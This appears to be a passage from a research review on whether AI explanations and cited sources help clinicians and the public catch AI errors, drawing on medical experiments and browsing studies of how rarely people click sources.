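Few people in those experiments knew much about threatened animals or the population of Brazil, so without a source they had little to check an explanation against. A doctor can check an AI's reasons for a diagnosis against her training, and often against the patient's scan. If expertise lets people use explanations to catch errors, experiments with clinicians should show it. The important comparison is between clinicians who see only the AI's verdict and clinicians who also see an explanation. Comparing either group with clinicians who work without the AI mostly measures how good the AI is.

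### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a model now several generations old, and did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

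| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with short justifications | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

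The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. For the list of five diagnoses, "followed" means the radiologist gave the first one.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's mistakes.

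But the last column of the table gives little support to that account. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Discrimination was 60 to 64 points with the reasoning and 51 to 65 without it. Only the list of five made radiologists clearly worse at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

GPT-4's own accuracy may explain part of the gain. It got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, and 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. That one extra case would add 5 points to the score of a radiologist who copied every answer. (She would also have beaten the average in all four groups, because GPT-4 alone did better than any of them.)

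The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally correct, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. Radiologists scored 94.0% on those cases with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 77.6% without AI. These percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and scores with any AI help were so high that a better explanation could hardly have raised them. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning improved the radiologists' judgement or only GPT-4's answers.

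The radiologists may also have paid limited attention to the reasoning. When a step-by-step diagnosis was right, they accepted it 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94% of the time if it was incorrect. They may simply have recognised the diagnosis from the scan.

The list of five somewhat resembles Miller's proposal to show people several options, but it ranked them and gave no evidence against any of them. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list, and in the other four it was missing. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. However, GPT-4 got more cases wrong in this format, and the cases may have differed in difficulty, so the table may exaggerate how much the list itself misled people.

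### Two melanoma studies

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a system that looks for features dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two such features, then explains its verdict by naming the features it used and outlining the relevant areas of the image.

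The study had 116 clinicians judge images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they judged correctly, rose from 66.2% alone to 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation added. The second increase could easily be due to chance.

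The clinicians agreed with 63% of the system's wrong diagnoses when they saw no explanation and 67.9% when they saw one. That difference could also be due to chance, and some clinicians would have made the same mistakes without the system. Explanations did reliably raise their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system's diagnoses by about 18%.

A second study from the same research group got a better result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked dermatologists' eye movements as they judged 16 images with an improved version of the system. Explanations raised balanced accuracy among 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain. Each image counted for 6.25 points, so the average gain was less than half an image per person. Accuracy improved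 for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

The researchers suggest several reasons why explanations helped this time, though nobody has tested which of them mattered. The newer system was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation it was most confident about instead of all of them. The dermatologists also had fewer tasks, since they did not have to rate their confidence and trust.

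Practice is another possible reason, because everyone judged the images first without explanations and then again with them. The researchers argue that doctors rarely remember medical images, but people can get better at a task without remembering particular images. Practice can't easily explain the whole difference between the studies, though, because the 2024 study also showed explanations last and found almost no gain.

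The eye tracking shows that dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the system. When the system gave only a diagnosis, their eyes paused an average of 14.2 times when they agreed with it and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. But when the system was wrong, explanations made no significant difference to how they looked at the case.

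The two studies also had different results on expertise. In the 2024 study, people with more experience of examining moles through a magnifying instrument gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely did this became less accurate. In the 2025 study, the gain was unrelated to years of experience.

### Biased advice

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations in an experiment with 121 health professionals. According to *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review that covers the experiment, the AI's advice was meant to be correct in every case. If the AI made no mistakes, as with the fake-news warnings, the experiment can't show whether explanations expose them.

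In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased so that it would make mistakes. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

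Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Adding the reported changes to that figure gives:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, far more than the ordinary ones raised it. Heat maps recovered about 2 of those points, but that may be due to chance. The margin of error runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect.

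These heat maps could have exposed the bias to a doctor who interpreted them correctly. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and whose heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. A doctor who sees a coloured patch over the bones has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, and then that bone density is a proxy for age. She may have only a minute or two for the case. The developer could have found the same bias by comparing the model's error rates across age groups, which is the sort of validation that Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

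### Reasons for a dose

Unlike most diagnoses, a dose can be slightly too high or too low. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's suggested doses alone, or those doses with feature weights, which show how strongly each piece of patient data influenced the AI's output.

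The AI's suggestion alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour from the doses doctors chose without advice, and by 85 ml an hour when it came with feature weights. The average shift for the blood-pressure drug was the same with and without the weights. Doctors took 79 seconds per case with the plain suggestion and 83 seconds with the weights. That difference was not reliable, so they can't have spent long studying the weights.

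On average, the doctors rated the usefulness of the weights at only about 2 out of 5. As with the general public, these ratings were a poor guide to behaviour, and they had no relation to how closely a doctor's prescriptions followed the AI's suggestions.

The study measures influence, and these cases have no agreed correct dose. Feature weights could therefore have made doctors follow good suggestions more and bad ones less without changing the average. Nagendran and colleagues also discuss earlier studies in which the advice was clearly wrong. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor advice about psychiatric drugs. In a third, on X-rays, specialists were considerably better than other doctors at rejecting bad advice, though not immune to it.

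Some of the intensive-care doctors complained that the weights made no physiological sense. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a set of interviews about AI in heart care, clinicians also compared feature weights with their own expectations. One approved of an explanation because it gave most weight to the blood marker the clinician would have picked. This check may catch a bizarre explanation, but it will miss a wrong prediction with conventional reasons. It can also count against an AI for finding a real pattern doctors don't know about, although finding such patterns is a large part of what they might want from an AI.

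In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the explanation is wrong. Their AI suggests insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the factors behind each suggestion. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared their choices with those of three specialists:

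| Help | Average difference from the specialists' dose | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| AI's dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| AI's dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

Explanations again added nothing statistically reliable to the accuracy of the dose, although a study with eight clinicians could easily miss a real benefit.

For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the factors and their weights to produce nonsensical explanations, and had experts check that none made sense by accident. They kept the AI's doses the same and did not tell the clinicians about the change. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the less experienced clinicians.

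This suggests that clinicians take in what an explanation says, at least when it is absurd. It also means that bad reasons can undo the benefit of sound advice. But the measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so part of the decline may come from clinicians becoming less confident, which would be a sensible reaction to a nonsensical explanation.

Less obviously, the study's regular explanations may hide faults in the model that chose the doses. He and colleagues had doctors review early versions, then added rules that made the explanations agree with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after an earlier cut in insulin. The original explanation treated the rise as a reason to lower the dose, and the revised one treated it as a reason to raise the dose. After the changes, experts judged 74.3% of the listed factors fully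 correct, up from 52.5%. But the rules changed only the explanations, not the model. If the model did use the blood sugar reading the wrong way round, the revised explanation would be more plausible but less faithful, because it would hide the fault.

### How strong the research is

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of AI for medical images. The median study had only ten clinicians. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. They put every study with fewer than ten clinicians in the high-risk group, but admit that such thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

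Of the 34 studies that directly measured decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, but some of the benefit came from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. For example, the review counts a study of 35 neurosurgeons as positive because their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with AI and heat maps. The AI's prediction alone raised it to 87.7%, and adding the heat maps brought no significant improvement. When the heat maps led the surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

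Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time on cases the researchers had chosen because the AI misclassified them.

Results also differed by type of explanation. Heat maps and feature weights, which 37 of the studies used, often got good ratings but did poorly in the more careful experiments. Among 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. In a real emergency department, 45 doctors saw an AI's predictions with heat maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heat maps, with or without added numbers,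 did not reduce overreliance. They left this experiment out of their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand.

The reviewers see more promise in explanations that use examples, such as similar past cases or altered images that would have led the AI to a different diagnosis. The evidence for this preference is thin. The best-designed study compared explanations on measures such as trust and satisfaction, and its 118 participants were not medical experts. The two studies that found a safety benefit had 10 and 16 clinicians.

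The review covers only explanations based on images, not those based on patient records or text. None of its studies measured whether patients did better, and none followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust the AI.

### Reasons in the model and evidence about the patient

Most of these experiments tested explanations of how a model works, such as heat maps and feature weights. Evidence about the patient or from the medical literature, such as a blood test or a guideline passage, is directly relevant to whether the output is right.

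*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that an intensive-care patient would soon die. Knowing this is useful to an engineer, because the model may go wrong if visiting habits change. A doctor could take it as a reason to distrust the prediction, but she can't use it to work out the right one, because it contains no information about the patient's heart or lungs.

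Some explanations belong to both groups. When the melanoma system names a grey pattern and outlines it, a dermatologist learns what the system detected and can check whether the pattern is there. A radiologist can likewise check step-by-step reasoning against the scan. These two kinds of explanation produced significant gains over a plain diagnosis, while feature weights and heat maps did not. These results fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, but both gains have other possible causes.

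Trials of evidence separate from the model's workings are harder to find. The two small studies that found a safety benefit come closest. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians were more accurate when given evidence for and against a diagnosis, much as Miller recommends, than when given a single prediction.

Medical literature is the most obvious source of evidence for a doctor or pharmacist. *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* says that AI systems that retrieve guideline text give more transparent and verifiable answers. Clinicians could check such answers, but this doesn't show whether busy clinicians do, or what they then decide.

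None of the experiments described here measured how showing clinicians a quoted passage from a guideline or drug document changes the number of wrong verdicts they accept. The hardest and most useful cases to test would be genuine passages that don't fit the patient, like the sentence on moderate kidney impairment or the statin guidance that excludes very high cholesterol. Expertise should matter most in these cases, because a layperson could confirm that the quotation is accurate and still miss why it doesn't apply.

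## What people do with sources in everyday use

Evidence can expose a wrong verdict only if somebody looks at it. In the experiments, researchers chose the task and made the evidence easy to open. Browsing records show that people open sources much less often in everyday use.

### Clicks in Google's summaries

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 American adults who let the centre track their browsing in March 2025. Google showed an AI-written summary for 18% of their searches. Nearly nine in ten of these summaries cited at least three sources, but people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

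Clicking was uncommon on all the search pages. People clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. Someone who doubts a summary can check it against an ordinary result on the same page, and Pew usually wouldn't count that as a click on a source.

Pew inferred clicks from the next page each person visited. It repeated the searches in April and checked whether that page was among the first three sources in the new summary. This method misses clicks on a fourth source, or on one that Google had replaced since March. It can also overcount, because when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary. In a later paper on the same data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) add that phones may show no sources until the user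 taps "Show more". The true click rate could easily be 2%, but it is probably not as high as 20%.

A small usability study found higher click rates than Pew, partly because it counted people rather than visits. Goodwin reports in *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews* that 7.4% of desktop users and 19% of phone users clicked on a citation, or about two of 27 and eight of 42. Each person did eight set searches, six of which produced a summary. If people click in 1% of visits, the chance that someone clicks at least once in six visits is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%, so the desktop figure fits Pew's. The phone figure is higher, but if each of the eight people clicked once, that is only about 3% of all phone visits. The participants also knew that researchers were recording their screens.

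Pew's comparison can't show that summaries reduce clicking, since people may ask different kinds of question when a summary appears. Agarwal and Sen tested whether they do in an experiment, reported in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*. As they explain in ProMarket, they followed more than 1,000 people for two weeks in early 2026. Participants installed a browser extension that removed the summaries for a randomly chosen group. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and people found search no more satisfying. Summaries therefore keep people away from pages where they might have noticed a mistake, though the experiment did not measure how often people ended up with a wrong answer.

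### Clicks in chatbots

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed record of what people do with a chatbot's sources, using browsing data from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People followed a link to an outside website in 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit to an outside website from ChatGPT in those ten months. The gap between ChatGPT and Google was almost as large within the same household.

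The 5.4% does not measure how often people check answers. Many sessions may have offered no source to click, because ChatGPT often answers from its training. Search Engine Land lists cases when it searches the web, such as when a user asks for sources or asks about recent events. Some of the visits that Shi and colleagues counted were also probably to shops or online tools. The rate was highest, at 13.6%, when people were also browsing sites for software developers, and it was 12.9% around academic sites. Those visitors may have been checking an answer, or just fetching code or a paper.

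The rate also depends on the unit counted, since a session can contain many messages. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that an earlier version of the paper found that people visited a link after 1.2% of messages in July 2025. Much the same behaviour can therefore be reported as 1.2% of messages, 5.4% of sessions or 25.6% of households.

### What people say

In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues, who ran the screenshot experiment, also surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. Most (94.7%) said they sometimes verified its answers, while 3.9% never did and 1.4% always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the AI's sources and seeing what other people had written about the topic. When asked why, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure of the facts for themselves, and 38.9% said they checked when the subject was important.

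Nearly everyone says they verify answers, yet three quarters of households never followed a link out of ChatGPT. Someone who checks one answer in a hundred can truthfully say "sometimes", and a separate web search or a question to a friend doesn't register as a click in the chatbot. People may also exaggerate a habit they think they ought to have.

*Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users in a British survey said they would click at least one media link in a response. Ipsos ran the survey for the AOP, a trade association of online publishers. Publishers lose income when people don't click, so they have an interest in showing that few do. Yet 26% is nearly five times the share of sessions in which Shi and colleagues recorded a visit, perhaps because the survey measured what people intend to do.

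The survey also suggests that trusting a source can discourage people from checking it. About a third of people felt no need to click when they completely trusted the source, as did about a third when they completely distrusted it. Readers who see a well-known newspaper's name beside a claim may therefore be reassured enough not to check whether the article supports the claim.

Warren, Eser and colleagues found similar reactions in interviews with eight Americans aged 16 to 29. Some took a link as a sign that the AI had done research, although AI agents often cite pages they have not opened. The interviewees liked having sources, but one said she probably wouldn't check them if she were in a rush. Several had followed links to websites that didn't exist. The interviewees preferred displays that quote the relevant passage, because these take less work to check.

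Interviewees disagreed about what a confidence score of 85% means. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident AI had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

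### Watching researchers check

Academic researchers have more reason than most people to verify what they read, and more practice at it. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 of them use AI tools for half an hour on their own work. The participants did not know in advance that the study was about verification.

Six people put off checking until they needed the information for something like a paper or thesis. Six noticed mistakes and accepted them anyway. One saw that a summary had confused GPT-4 with GPT-4V, a version that can read images, but decided the error made no difference to her. She did check where the paper's data came from, which was what she wanted to know.

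Participants did not always choose sensibly what to check. When they asked for summaries, they checked some details for papers they already knew but often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers, where they were less likely to notice a mistake. One participant confirmed that a quotation was genuine and then didn't check the next two.

Attempts to check sources often failed. Two participants followed links that led to a missing page or the wrong one. Another asked for sources three times and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Some searched a paper for a phrase from the AI's answer and found nothing, because the AI had paraphrased the paper. One opened a paper, which would look like successful verification in a browsing record, but believed the tool's incorrect claim that it was a systematic review and discarded it.

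An evidence record that quotes the passage and gives its location would remove several of these obstacles, but it would not help people who have decided to put off checking.

### Why people open more sources in experiments

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a link for 22–28% of the answers that came with sources, and only 45 of the 308 people (15%) opened a link every time they could. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The 64% is more comparable to the 15% than to the 22–28%, because both are shares of people rather than answers.

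Two other experiments allow the same calculation. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), 91 people could press buttons to see evidence for and against an option. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people a chatbot's answers to six questions, let them search the web freely and logged the pages they visited.

| Experiment | Where the evidence was | Chances to open it | People who opened it every time |
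|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Web links with the answer | 4 | 15% |
| Yazan and colleagues | Anywhere on the web, with a search button beside the chatbot | 6 | 41% |
| *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* | Behind buttons on the same page | 4 | 63% |
| Warren and colleagues | In documents on the same page | 8 | 64% |

Effort explains part of this pattern. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. They received $3.75 however well they did, so reading longer earned them nothing extra. Where the evidence was on the same page, people could see it with one click and didn't have to search a website for the relevant part.

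Payment can't explain the difference between links and embedded documents, because Warren and colleagues also paid a fixed amount, slightly less per hour. But payment may help explain why people check more in experiments than at home, since someone paid for half an hour has less reason to hurry. Yazan and colleagues added a bonus of 10 pence for each correct answer, which may be one reason so many of their participants searched the web.

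Instructions probably also affect how often people look at sources. Warren and colleagues told people to imagine that they had to publish an assessment of each claim, which encourages them to look at the evidence. However, in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and still found low click rates. The highest was about 12%, for ChatGPT. If that is the percentage of references clicked, it is less striking, because ChatGPT gave between nine and ten references per answer, so the students would have opened about one per answer.

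Stakes are unlikely to explain the differences between these experiments, because a wrong answer had little or no consequence for participants in any of them. Stakes do seem to matter in everyday life, judging by the survey and by the researchers who checked only what they planned to publish.

Habit may matter as much as any of these. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 82 people visited pages outside AI tools for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Checking depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the question. People who trusted chatbots checked less, and participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong.

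None of these experiments measured the effect of effort alone. To do that, researchers would have to show the same passage to some people on the page and to others behind a link, and keep the task and pay the same.

### What a missing click can mean

A missing click doesn't prove overreliance, because click records don't show whether the answer was wrong or whether the person accepted it. Shi and colleagues note that in a session without a visit, the person may have been satisfied with the answer, abandoned the task, or made a visit that the data didn't link to ChatGPT.

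People who don't click a chatbot's links may still check its answer elsewhere. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot had linked to only 1% of the non-AI pages that people visited. A record of clicks on its links would have missed nearly all of this checking, though some of it may have been only a glance at search results.

In everyday life, it's harder to tell how often people check an AI's answers elsewhere. Shi and colleagues followed 1,008 households that started using ChatGPT regularly. The households' use of ordinary search engines rose for about four weeks, which could include some checking of ChatGPT's answers. By weeks 20 to 30 it had fallen by about 39% of its earlier average, so people had not made a habit of searching again after every answer. The study can't show that ChatGPT caused either change.

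People often have no reason to check a source. Someone who asks for a birthday message doesn't need one, and a pharmacist who already knows the dose can see that the answer is right. Failing to open a source matters more when the answer is important and the person can't judge it on their own.

Finally, readers can benefit from other people's checks. Suppose 1,000 people see the same summary containing an error, 1% of them open the source, and each of those ten has a 20% chance of noticing and reporting the error. The chance that at least one person reports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If Google then corrects the summary, later readers avoid the error without opening the source. This works less well for chatbots, which write a new answer for each conversation, so the person who receives an error may be the only one who sees it.
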